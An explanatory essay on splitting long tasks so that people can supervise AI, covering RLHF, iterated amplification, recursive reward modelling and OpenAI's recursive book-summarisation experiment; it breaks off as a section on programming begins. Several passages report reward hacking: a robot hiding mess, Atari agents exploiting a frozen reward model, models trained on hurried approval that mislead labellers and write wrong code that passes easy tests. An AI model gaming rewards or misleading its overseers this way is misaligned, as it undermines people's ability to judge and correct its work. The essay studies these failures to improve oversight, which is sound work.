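# Splitting long tasks into parts so that people can supervise AI on them

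## Why some tasks take too long to label, and what splitting them is meant to do

Developers train large language models (AI systems that write text and, increasingly, carry out work on a computer) partly on labels, which are human judgements of the models' output. A person picks the better of two answers, scores a summary or corrects a program, and training then moves the model towards output that people would judge more favourably. This works as long as people can label quickly, but for some tasks they cannot. An expert can take days to review a large program carefully, and nobody can say for certain whether a business plan was good until the business has traded for a while.

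One proposed answer is decomposition, which means splitting the task into subtasks whose answers help a person do or judge the whole, collecting labels on the subtasks, and combining the results into an answer to the whole task or a verdict on it. The last step is called recombination, and a subtask small enough for a person to handle directly is called a leaf task. Decomposition is part of research on scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues define in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) as the ability to supply reliable labels, rewards or critiques even after models reach roughly human-level performance.

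### How labels train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning. A model, called an agent, tries actions and receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent towards actions that bring more of it. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Answering emails or running a company has no score, so developers use human labels to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would score an output. Its predictions then serve as the reward. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explain that a reward model is needed because an agent may take weeks of play to learn one Atari game, and no person could label every move.

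*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). $R^*$ is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. Establishing it typically takes several experts working without a time limit, which costs too much to do at scale. $R^{human}$ is the score that real people give, usually in limited time. $R^{train}$ is the score from a reward model, a cheap automatic substitute for $R^{human}$, and training directly raises only $R^{train}$. Mistakes can enter when $R^{human}$ is used in place of $R^*$, and again when $R^{train}$ is used in place of $R^{human}$. If people tend to approve confident nonsense, the reward model learns to approve it too, and the agent learns to produce it.

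Reward hacking means scoring a high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an office free of visible mess and might therefore disable its own vision. Fresh labels help prevent this. Leike and colleagues describe Atari experiments in which researchers froze the reward model and kept training the agent. The predicted reward rose while the real game score collapsed, because there was no new feedback to close the loopholes that the agent had found. The number of rounds therefore matters as well as the number of labels. In each round, the agent works, people label the work, and training adjusts the agent.

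### Two delays

Suppose a company wants to train an agent to set up a small coffee-subscription business. The job takes about six months and consists of twelve two-week subtasks. These include surveying the competition, drawing up a budget, choosing a price, finding a roaster, building the website and, at the end, running the first renewal campaign. This is a long-horizon task, meaning one with many steps that depend on one another and take hours to months to do or to judge.

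Two things delay the label. The first is the judging time, the 30 hours that the overseer (the person who supplies the feedback) needs to read the agent's correspondence, accounts and code. The second is the outcome delay, since the overseer cannot know whether the business works until the 24 weeks are over. Hiring more overseers produces more labels but does not shorten the outcome delay, which depends on when customers renew their subscriptions.

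If the company has ten overseers who can each spend 30 hours a week judging, they can judge ten whole plans a week. If the company launches ten plans, waits for the outcome and then spends a week judging, a round takes 25 weeks and two rounds fit in a year. If it instead launches ten new plans every week, it gets ten labels a week from week 25 onwards, or 280 by the end of the year. However, 250 of those labels are for plans the agent started before it had learned from any label.

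Suppose the plan is split into twelve parts that each take two and a half hours to judge, so judging all of them still takes 30 hours. Suppose also that the agent can start from partly finished plans, so it can practise the ninth subtask without first doing the eight before it. If an overseer can judge each part as soon as the agent finishes it, a round takes three weeks.

| Arrangement | Wait before judging starts | Rounds in a year | Labels in the first year, with staggered starts |
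|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plans, judged after the outcome | 24 weeks | 2 | 280 |
| Parts, judged only after the outcome | up to 24 weeks | 2 | 3,360 |
| Parts, judged as the agent finishes them | 2 weeks | 17 | 6,000 |

The label counts overstate the benefit of splitting, since each label on a part covers only a twelfth of a plan. Six thousand of these labels cover the equivalent of 500 plans, compared with 280 without the split. The number of rounds increases much more, from two to seventeen, entirely because there is no need to wait.

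A split reduces human work when the parts are quicker to judge, but it reduces the outcome delay only if someone can judge a part before the outcome is known. An accountant can check in week four that the budget adds up, and a tester can order a bag of coffee through the website the day it opens. Whether the price was right depends on how many subscribers renew, so a manager who labels the price early is making a forecast. Such forecasts may be good enough to train on, but Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, warn that any short-term stand-in for a long-term result is risky. For instance, an agent that maximises users' reported satisfaction may manipulate them into giving high ratings.

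Splitting a task may not even save human work. In the coffee example, the hours per plan did not change. The total would have fallen to 24 hours if each part had taken an hour and a half and the overseer had needed six more hours to check whether the parts fitted together. It would have risen to 34 hours if each part had taken two hours and the check had taken ten.

Some evidence suggests that judging work piece by piece can take longer than judging it whole. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. On some tasks the lawyers scored each document against a list of criteria; on others they read two documents and picked the better one. The median time was 4.73 minutes with the list and 1.92 minutes for a comparison. The researchers had varied the model's instructions to produce documents at three quality levels, and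 the comparisons recovered the intended order far better (a rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for the lists). On about three-quarters of the individual criteria, a better and a worse document got the same points.

This result should be discounted somewhat, because the better documents were also longer, and the researchers estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance is associated with length. Comparing documents is also easier than giving them absolute scores, whether or not the scoring is split into parts. And unlike a bare preference, an itemised score shows which part of a document failed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that twelve small judgements must be cheaper or better than one large one.

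### Quality, throughput and latency

An AI may take so many actions that people don't have time to check them all, even though a person could understand any one of them given enough time. Buck Shlegeris, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, considers this case more central than the one discussions of scalable oversight often start from, in which an AI is too clever for any human to follow. A reply to his essay gives an example in which an agent submits a change to a large program, and the reviewer has to understand the surrounding code, the tests the agent added and the purpose of the change before judging whether it is good or harmful.

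On this view, the amount of human labour budgeted for each action determines how subtle a fault the overseer can catch. A method of oversight is worth having if it yields better labels for the same amount of human work. Splitting a task into parts is one attempt to achieve this.

For a fixed level of quality, Shlegeris says labelling can fall short because throughput is too low, meaning the budget does not buy enough labels, or because latency is too high, meaning the labels arrive too late. Late labels leave agents idle while they wait for approval to take a risky action, and make training that runs alongside the labelling less effective. The staggered coffee plans show that throughput can improve while latency does not. Staggering raised throughput to ten labels a week but left latency at 25 weeks. The overseers therefore had nothing to judge for the first 24 weeks, then spent 25 of the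 remaining 28 grading plans from an agent that had learned nothing from their grades.

Shlegeris also suggests that if larger models turn out to learn from fewer examples, the best policy might be to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each. Thirty hours per label would then be acceptable, but the wait would still be 24 weeks.

People can label more work in the same time if an AI chooses what they review. The annotators behind *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on AI judges, reviewed only agent runs in which an AI judge had flagged at least one error. They did not have to do the more laborious work of searching for errors themselves. If developers used such a filter to produce training labels, no person would see a run whose errors every AI judge had missed.

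Spending more money or waiting for results does not solve the problem either. In the conference talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) says that when the right answer is not available, people usually check a model's work by looking at the outcome, for example by running a program, or by paying someone more expert for a better label. He expects both methods to reach a limit, because at some point there is no better expert to hire, and nobody wants to answer a question such as whether an agent's actions would harm a person by letting the actions happen.

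### Why hurried labels are no answer

One way to deal with slow judging is to set a time limit. Wen and colleagues tested what happens when people label in a hurry and a model trains on that kind of feedback. They used two tasks whose right answers they already knew. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. They had the passage, which ran to about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), in front of them, and the model had supplied an answer and an argument for it. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers compared the model before and after reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and a general one trained on people's preferences between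 chatbot replies.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

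After training, labellers approved of the model's answers more often, but correctness barely changed. They spent no less time checking. On the reading task they used their full three minutes both before and after training, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540). The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that the students wrote. This is close to what the researchers had rewarded, since $R^{train}$ for programming consisted of passing the two easiest tests.

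For a time, people cited this result as proof that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading experiment was far from ordinary. The training program cut each story off so early that in 86 to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was never given the story. Under those conditions, a model can only learn to sound right. Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used the general reward model, this time with a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return, so the original effect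 looks fragile as well as artificial.

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues ran experiments on only one of the three settings. For programming, they just note that roughly a third of the problem statements were cut short, and they did not repeat the study with human labellers. They accept the general worry that a model trained on human approval has an incentive to mislead. The original researchers told them that the judge's information was limited on purpose, since real labellers cannot check long texts either.

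The dispute does not affect the error rates from before training. The labels were already poor then, before any reinforcement learning could exploit them. People who had three minutes to choose between two options were wrong about 41 to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A model's work can also become harder to check when nobody rewards the model for pleasing people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers, which a program could verify. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than those it wrote before this training.

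The researchers then trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and rewarded the large model for correct solutions that the verifier also accepted. In a second role, the large model was rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, which gave the verifier harder examples to learn from. After several rounds, people could judge the solutions from the first role as accurately and quickly as they had judged the untrained model's. The large model also improved at mathematics, though less than the model trained for correctness alone. Judging time therefore depends partly on how the model has learned to write, and developers can shorten it if they accept somewhat lower performance.

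Help from an AI can also compensate for a lack of time. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Working alone, four of the five participants averaged 49%. The researchers excluded the fifth, who scored 89%. On this task and a second one of specialised exam questions, participants who could question an unreliable chatbot gained up to 36 percentage points and beat the chatbot's own score by about ten points. These results are encouraging, though the groups were very small.

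Giving people more time may do little on its own to improve their accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people worked at their own pace to check values that an AI had extracted from tables, and the time they took barely correlated with their accuracy (below 0.04). This does not prove that time is useless, since harder items can take longer and still go wrong. But it suggests that people need something to do with the time, such as answering a smaller question or checking a specific claim.

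### Where the idea came from

Amodei and colleagues included scalable oversight in a list of research problems in 2016. In their example, a cleaning robot should maximise how happy its user would be with the office after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. No user will do that for every training example, so the developer relies on signs that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may learn to hide the mess under the rug. One remedy they propose is to give the robot the user's detailed evaluation only occasionally and let it learn which of the quick signs predict that evaluation.

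The paper also suggests hierarchical reinforcement learning, an early form of splitting. A top-level agent takes a few broad actions, each of which lasts a long time, and delegates them to sub-agents, which may delegate further. The top-level agent rewards each sub-agent for completing its piece, so sub-agents get frequent feedback even if the whole task is rarely evaluated. One weakness, noted in a footnote, is that a sub-agent may earn its reward without serving the goal of the agent above it. People need not look at the parts, because the frequent rewards come from the higher agent.

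Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei brought people into the splitting itself. Their method, iterated amplification, trains a question-answering model $X$ with the help of a human expert $H$. Four processes run side by side:

1. The expert takes a question, asks $X$ a series of subquestions, reads the answers and composes an answer to the original question.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns to imitate the expert's choices of subquestions and the way the expert combines the answers.
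3. $H'$ and copies of $X$ work through many more questions in the same manner.
4. $X$ trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, so that it learns to give directly the answer that had taken a whole team of copies to produce.

Researchers call the last step distillation. At the start, $X$ answers at random, and the expert can answer only questions that need no help. $X$ learns to answer those. The expert can then rely on $X$ for simple pieces and answer somewhat harder questions, which $X$ learns in turn, and so on. For this to work, the expert working with several copies of $X$ needs to be only slightly better than $X$ alone.

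The experiments used five toy problems. In one of them, the model sees a fixed shuffle $\sigma$ of up to 64 items and has to say where item $x$ ends up after many repetitions. For an even number of repetitions the split is exact:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x))$$

A model can work out where an item lands after 40 shuffles by finding where it lands after 20, then where an item in that position lands after 20 more. It keeps halving the number until it reaches a single shuffle, which it can look up. Ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples for such problems. With amplification, the model learned almost as fast from between 6,000 and 24,000 requests for a decomposition, but used about twice the computation per question.

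That saving is striking, but no human took part in the experiments. A hand-written algorithm served as the expert, and every problem could be split cleanly. The experiments show that the loop can progress from easy questions to hard ones without failing, but the paper states that they don't show whether people can decompose real tasks.

The toy problems also had no outcome delay, unlike the paper's main example, which compares two designs for a public transit system. Each new data point on long-term results there takes ten years to arrive. The paper splits the comparison into usefulness, cost and risks, and splits these again, down to items such as average waiting times and the price of comparable projects. A person can judge each of these items now, but most are estimates, and the expert decides how to weigh them. Amplification avoids the ten-year wait by training on a well-organised forecast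 instead of the result. If the experts share a mistaken belief about how passengers behave, splitting the task won't reveal the mistake before the system is running.

Leike and colleagues proposed splitting up the evaluation of a task instead of the task itself. In recursive reward modelling, people first train an agent $A_1$ on a task they can evaluate unaided. That agent then helps them evaluate the work of a more capable agent $A_2$, which helps with $A_3$, and so on. Suppose $A_2$ writes fantasy novels. Reading each one in full would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the person uses their reports to score the novel. A later experiment on summarising whole books tested a similar approach. For an agent that writes research papers, the assistant would check, among other things, whether the experiments were done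 correctly and whether the paper reports them accurately.

The proposal assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support this with an analogy from computer science, where finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. They concede that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is as hard as giving one, and suggest asking for an explanation as well.

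They also require the split to be exhaustive. If no assistant looks at some aspect of the novel, the next agent may handle that aspect in any way, since its reward doesn't depend on it. One agent could propose a split and another could look for anything the split leaves out.

Leike and colleagues list delayed effects among the reasons a task can be hard to evaluate, and their example is the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. Assistants make it quicker to evaluate a novel because all the evidence is on the page, but the evidence about the gene does not exist yet. Assistants can still improve the forecast of its effects. Leike and colleagues also mention that real-world outcomes might later supply feedback on how the task was split, but that feedback would come only after the full delay.

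### How errors accumulate

Splitting a task multiplies the places where something can go wrong. If a task has $n$ steps, each step is right with probability $p$, the errors are independent, and one wrong step spoils the whole, then

$$P(\text{whole is right}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, the formula gives about a 37% chance of success. The twelve-part coffee business succeeds 89% of the time if each part is 99% reliable, and 54% of the time if each is 95% reliable. For a 90% chance of overall success, each part must be 99.1% reliable if there are twelve parts, and about 99.9% reliable if there are a hundred.

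In toy experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that the team answering questions one level deeper was always slightly less accurate than the single model one level up, because a deep answer depends on several shallower ones. Training kept this loss of accuracy small. Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes in a simple assistant grow into larger mistakes in the agents it helps to train, or whether several assistants checking one another could limit them.

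Real tasks can be more or less likely to succeed than the formula predicts. Overseers can find a wrong step and have it redone, which raises the chance of success. Errors that occur together also raise it. If one shared misunderstanding caused every failure in the hundred steps, the steps would either all fail or all succeed, and the whole task would be right 99% of the time. But an AI checker with the same misunderstanding would miss all hundred errors when they did occur.

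The formula also leaves out mistakes that belong to no single part. The website promises delivery in two days but the roaster's contract allows five, even though each document is exactly what its overseer asked for. Somebody has to read the two together to catch the conflict, and that time counts towards the judging time of the whole.

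## Summarising whole books from summaries of their parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried decomposition on a real task, with people supplying the labels. They trained versions of GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time, to summarise entire novels. The team included Paul Christiano, who had earlier proposed iterated amplification, and Jan Leike, who had earlier proposed recursive reward modelling.

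Summarising a novel has a long judging time but no outcome delay, so the experiment tests only whether splitting saves human work.

### Building the tree

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words, but the books averaged more than 100,000 words. A short program therefore cut each book into passages, at chapter or paragraph breaks where it could, and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined neighbouring summaries for the model to summarise again, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. The researchers call this structure a tree and each summarising task a node.

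| Level | Input | Nodes in a typical book | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | A passage of about 600 tokens | 200 | 128 tokens |
| First | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 20 | 192 tokens |
| Second | Up to 8 first-level summaries | 3 | 384 tokens |
| Whole book | The second-level summaries | 1 | 384 tokens |

Only the leaf tasks involve summarising the book's own words. Each task above them summarises other summaries, and the text usually shrinks by a factor of five to ten at each step. A single model could handle all the tasks, since each one turns a text into a shorter one.

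A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the program also supplied as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. A model summarising pages 5 and 6 would also be given the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. Supplying the earlier text itself worked less well, because the model did not have enough room to use it.

### Training one node at a time

Labellers gave two kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, they wrote the summary for a node and the model learned to imitate it. In a comparison, they read two of the model's summaries and picked the better one. They judged summaries on coverage, accuracy and coherence, and higher up the tree also on whether they described larger developments instead of listing events. They judged each summary relative to its length, so that the model could not get a better rating simply by writing more.

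The comparisons trained a reward model, which gives each summary a score $r$ such that

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = r(A) - r(B)$$

A summary that scores one point higher than another should be preferred about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trained the summarising model to score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations. The team repeated this cycle many times with fresh labels.

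The best model available helped its overseers by writing the summaries that served as input for nodes above the leaves. A labeller comparing two summaries of 13 consecutive passages had to read at most about 1,700 tokens of input, instead of 7,800 tokens of the novel.

Each node was its own episode, a self-contained attempt with its own reward, and no reward passed between nodes. Suppose the summary of an early passage leaves out a key that later opens the murderer's desk. The final summary cannot explain the ending and scores badly, but the early summary's score does not change. This arrangement gives the model quick feedback but no reward for keeping details that matter only later.

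The team first trained the model on the opening passages of each book, then added the first node above them, and later trained on the whole tree. They chose this order because the model's summaries become its inputs higher in the tree, so whenever training changed the leaf summaries, the nodes above received texts unlike any in the earlier training data. More training on the leaves also tended to improve the summaries one level up.

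### The saving in human time

Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarise it. A typical subtask, either writing one summary or making three comparisons, took 10 to 15 minutes. A whole-book summary therefore took more than 50 times as much human time as a single subtask. Wu and colleagues estimate that the effort behind 100,000 labels would have covered at most 2,000 books.

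Splitting books into parts saved time because nobody had to label every node in a book's tree. A typical tree has more than 220 nodes, and at 10 to 15 minutes each, labelling all of them once would take 37 to 55 hours, roughly three to four times as long as reading the book and writing one summary. Models trained on only the first subtree (the opening 10 to 13 passages and the node directly above them) could still summarise entire books. Labelling that subtree once takes about two to three and a half hours.

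The main point of the experiment for AI safety, according to Christiano, is that the amount of human data need not grow with the length of the book, or grows at most with its logarithm, because a longer book mostly adds more summarising tasks of a familiar kind.

Comparisons were also quicker than demonstrations. On a leaf task, labellers spent about 2.5 minutes reading and 4 minutes writing a summary. When they compared three summaries after one reading, each comparison took about 1.8 minutes in all. In a test on leaf tasks with a smaller model, 10,000 demonstrations plus 10,000 comparisons produced much better summaries than 20,000 demonstrations, even though the comparisons took less human time than the additional 10,000 demonstrations.

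Labelling whole books need not take quite as much reading as the figure of 2,000 books suggests. Someone who has spent 12 hours on a novel can judge many summaries of it, as the labellers did in the final evaluation, so there is less reading time per label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that readers could also write several summaries of each book, though the researchers found it hard to get distinct ones. Either way, the labels would come from relatively few books.

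### How good the summaries were

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which had been available when GPT-3 was trained. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model summaries were better.

In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which is close to the average for human summaries, and over 15% scored 5. The model's average was far below the human average. Its summaries often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model did better on non-fiction than fiction, and all six non-fiction books were among the eleven with the highest average ratings.

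Training on the whole tree gave no clear benefit over training on the first subtree, and the last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Poor summaries lower down may have made the labels higher up less reliable, since labellers agreed less often when the input was incoherent. Another possible reason is that leaf tasks made up only about a third of the training episodes, although they are by far the most numerous tasks when the model summarises a book. The researchers also could not rule out a bug in their code.

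The experiment shows that people can train a model on small pieces and one level of recombination, and that the skill carries over to the rest of the tree. It does not show that human feedback near the top, where the whole book is judged, improves the result, so the evidence for decomposition is incomplete.

### What the tree lost

Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than the summaries at any single level. Mistakes from every level reach the final text, and a node near the top cannot correct them because its input contains none of the book's original text. The $p^n$ formula is too strict here, since a summary can still be good despite many small omissions, but mistakes accumulate in the same way.

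The labelling rule made this harder to fix. Labellers judged each summary only against its direct input, not against the part of the book that input covered. If a leaf summary has the wrong brother inherit the house, a first-level summary that repeats the mistake should still be rated fully accurate. The final summary can therefore get the plot wrong even when every label above the leaf follows the instructions.

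Some mistakes begin at the leaf, where the model summarises a single passage, because the passage is too short to include the context it needs. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller who had only the same passage could easily have approved that summary.

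Even careful summaries of each passage would lose some important information. An early detail in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter. Signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary but together form a main theme of the book. The final summary would then omit that theme even though nobody made a mistake at any step.

The model sometimes filled gaps with what it had learned before the experiment. When it summarised a prequel to the *Hunger Games* novels, it mentioned characters who appear only in the original trilogy. It also translated "you-know-who" as Voldemort when given a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed. Such knowledge can make a summary of a famous book look better than it would if the model relied on the tree of summaries alone, so the final test used new books.

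### Letting people return to the text

Wu and colleagues found one remedy most appealing: labellers would judge each summary against the full stretch of the book it covers, using the lower summaries as an aid and consulting the original whenever those seemed confused or contradictory. A model that answers questions about the text could help them. The team did not try this remedy because their models could take in too little text, and because it would have complicated the software, made the labellers' work harder and used up some of the time that splitting had saved.

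Ou and Lapata (2025) automated part of this idea in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. They note that repeated merging can amplify invented details, and they gave the model source passages at each merge. They tested this on 151 sets of court documents and 194 books, all longer than 100,000 tokens. The most consistent version kept the lower summaries and added important sentences extracted from the original. Replacing the summaries with source passages improved some accuracy measures more (by about 10 points on one, for the smaller model on books), but the summaries were still needed for good coverage. All the scores came from automatic measures, so the study does not establish how much human checking the extra passages would save.

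### Fixed and learned splits

The program in the 2021 experiment split every book by length, regardless of the story. Wu and colleagues also describe a general version in which a model chooses the split. At each step, the model either answers the task or asks for one subtask, and it can base its next request on the subtask's answer. The researchers left this version for later work.

Christiano gives the example of a character who appears in chapter two but not in the summary of chapter one. The model could ask who the character is, and a copy that had read chapter one could reply. The fixed tree has no way to send a question back down. In retrospect, he thought the team should probably have started with more complicated splits, like this one that lets the model ask questions.

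A small side experiment suggests that the instructions for summarising each part matter a great deal. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and films and added the relevant one to the instructions at every summarising step, so that each summary would keep information that helped to answer it. By their own count, the final summaries contained correct answers to 29 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Including partly correct answers, the totals were 37 and 22.

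Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, provide a way to describe this effect. They measure the loss at each stage as the negative logarithm of the share of the score that survives it. The losses then add up:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{aggregation}} + L_{\text{model}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss that remains even if every part is done perfectly and the results are combined in the best possible way. $L_{\text{aggregation}}$ comes from combining good partial answers badly, and $L_{\text{model}}$ comes from mistakes in the parts. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. If each worker reports only the second-smallest number in its section, the right answer may be lost. If each reports the two smallest, $L_{\text{task}}$ is zero. Losing a theme that is too faint to appear in any chapter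 summary is part of $L_{\text{task}}$, and better workers cannot recover the theme unless someone changes what they report.

By 2025, models could choose useful splits for some tasks. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long input outside the model and let the model write code to search it, cut it up and call other models on the pieces. One test used questions whose answers depend on nearly every pair of entries in a list. The list was only about 32,000 tokens long, well within what GPT-5 could read at once, but GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly. It scored 58 when it could call models on pieces of the list, and 76 when those calls could branch further, up to three levels deep. The team also trained a small model on 1,000 examples of this method, which raised its scores by a median of 28%.

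These tests had known answers, so the researchers could score the results without asking people to judge the pieces. Book summaries have no known answers to score against, and if a model chose how to split the book, someone would have to check that choice too. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model gives a subtask to a copy of itself, which returns only its final answer and discards its reasoning. That keeps each text short, but an overseer who sees only the returned answer is in the same position as a labeller who sees only the lower summaries.

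Christiano is more concerned about tasks that are too big for people to judge directly and that nobody has found a good way to split. Developers would then have to train on some measure of the finished result. They would carry out a plan to see whether it earned a high reward, rather than judging beforehand whether it looked good, and the problems of reward hacking would return. He therefore saw the book experiment as practice for cases in which people can no longer judge the work directly, even though he expected its summaries to be worse than those of a model trained on the whole task at once.

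### Models that read the whole book

In 2021, no available GPT-3 model could fit a novel into its input, so reading the whole book at once was not an option. Many models can now do this, so a developer who wants a summary no longer needs a tree of partial summaries. This raises the question of whether reading everything at once removes the losses that the tree caused.

Working on larger pieces of a book seems to help with some kinds of mistake. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, had people assess AI summaries of 26 new books. Claude 3 Opus, which worked on pieces of up to 180,000 tokens, enough to fit most of the books whole, got 91% of its claims right. GPT-4, with pieces of about 2,000 tokens, got 78%. But GPT-4 Turbo also got 78% with pieces of 100,000 tokens, so differences between the models may matter more than the size of the pieces. Readers found mistakes in the order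 of events in about a third of the summaries from the two models with large pieces, against 46 to 62% for the others. Larger pieces did not consistently reduce omissions, which readers complained of in 52% of Claude's summaries, 65% of GPT-4's and 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's.

Models that read long stretches of a book at once tend to give too much space to its ending. Kim and colleagues found this in the models they gave large pieces, and Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, found it in more recent models. Hicke and Hamilton's team asked nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to summarise 150 novels, matched every sentence to the chapters it described, and compared the results with plot summaries on Wikipedia. The models concentrated more on the endings than the human writers did. By contrast, labellers in the 2021 experiment had complained that GPT-3 focused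 too much on earlier material.

Xu and colleagues argue that splitting a long enough text must work better than giving it whole to a single model, provided that the single model's loss grows faster than in proportion to the text's length and the loss on each short piece stays below a fixed limit. In their tests, models such as GPT-4o became much worse at finding facts once the input passed tens of thousands of tokens. The argument does not establish how long a text must be before splitting works better than a newer model, and that length may exceed that of any novel.

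Famous books complicate the comparison, since a model may remember them. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of 25 classics written with and without the full text. Summaries written with the full text were usually judged more complete, but those written from memory sometimes did better for *Ulysses*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and a few others. The judges were AI models whose instructions concerned completeness and did not mention accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about which summaries were more faithful. It does show that a model given a whole book will not necessarily use all of it.

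### Checking the summaries

People do not seem to have become much faster at checking. Kim and colleagues hired people who had already read the books for pleasure, so no one had to read them for the study. Even so, checking five summaries of one book took about 11 hours, or more than two hours per summary, and cost $40 per summary. An AI had already divided the summaries into separate claims, about 120 per book, and each claim took around five and a half minutes to check. The annotators spent part of that time explaining their verdicts and finding supporting quotations. One annotator could tell immediately whether a claim about a theme was true but struggled to find a passage that proved it.

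Half of the false claims the researchers analysed required indirect reasoning to refute. This helps explain why dividing a summary into claims does not make it quick to check. Each claim is short, but the evidence for or against it may be spread over several hundred pages.

AI checkers have improved, but they were poor at first. The best checker in Kim and colleagues' tests read the whole book for every claim and scored only 0.58 on false claims, where 1 means catching every false claim with no false alarms. *One Thousand and One Pairs* used pairs of nearly identical true and false claims about 67 recent novels. Human readers found the task easy, while GPT-4o, the best of the ten models tested, got 55.8% of the pairs right.

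More recently, *LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could tell faithful summaries from flawed ones. On texts of about 100,000 tokens, the best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. The test had only 100 summaries at that length, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.90. AI models had inserted many of the errors on purpose, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural mistakes. Newer models may do better, but a checker with this accuracy would accept many bad summaries or reject many good ones.

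Splitting the check did not reliably help. In one *LongNovel* experiment, a program paired short segments of each summary with relevant parts of the novel, and the summary passed only if every segment passed. For the older model DeepSeek-v3, this reduced accuracy at 100,000 tokens from 0.67 to 0.50, no better than guessing. For GPT-5.2, it made almost no difference (0.74 and 0.75). The researchers think that the weaker model made too many mistakes on individual segments, and that these accumulated because every segment had to pass.

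One advantage of the tree is that a person can trace a surprising fact in the final summary back through the intermediate summaries to the original passage. This isn't possible when a model reads the whole book at once, unless it also cites its sources, and Ou and Lapata found that the models they tested struggled to cite accurately. Matching summary sentences to chapters could provide a substitute. Hicke and colleagues gave models one chapter at a time, to avoid the problems of long inputs, and asked which sentences of a summary described it. On four novels that experts had matched by hand, the best model scored 88 out of 100. An index like this could show a checker which chapter to read for a doubtful claim, but it would not help them find an important event that the summary had left out.

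## Helping people repair programs they struggle to understand

The book experiment split every text by length, whether or not that suited the people judging the pieces. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured which ways of splitting a program helped people repair it faster, then used those measurements to train models to produce better splits.

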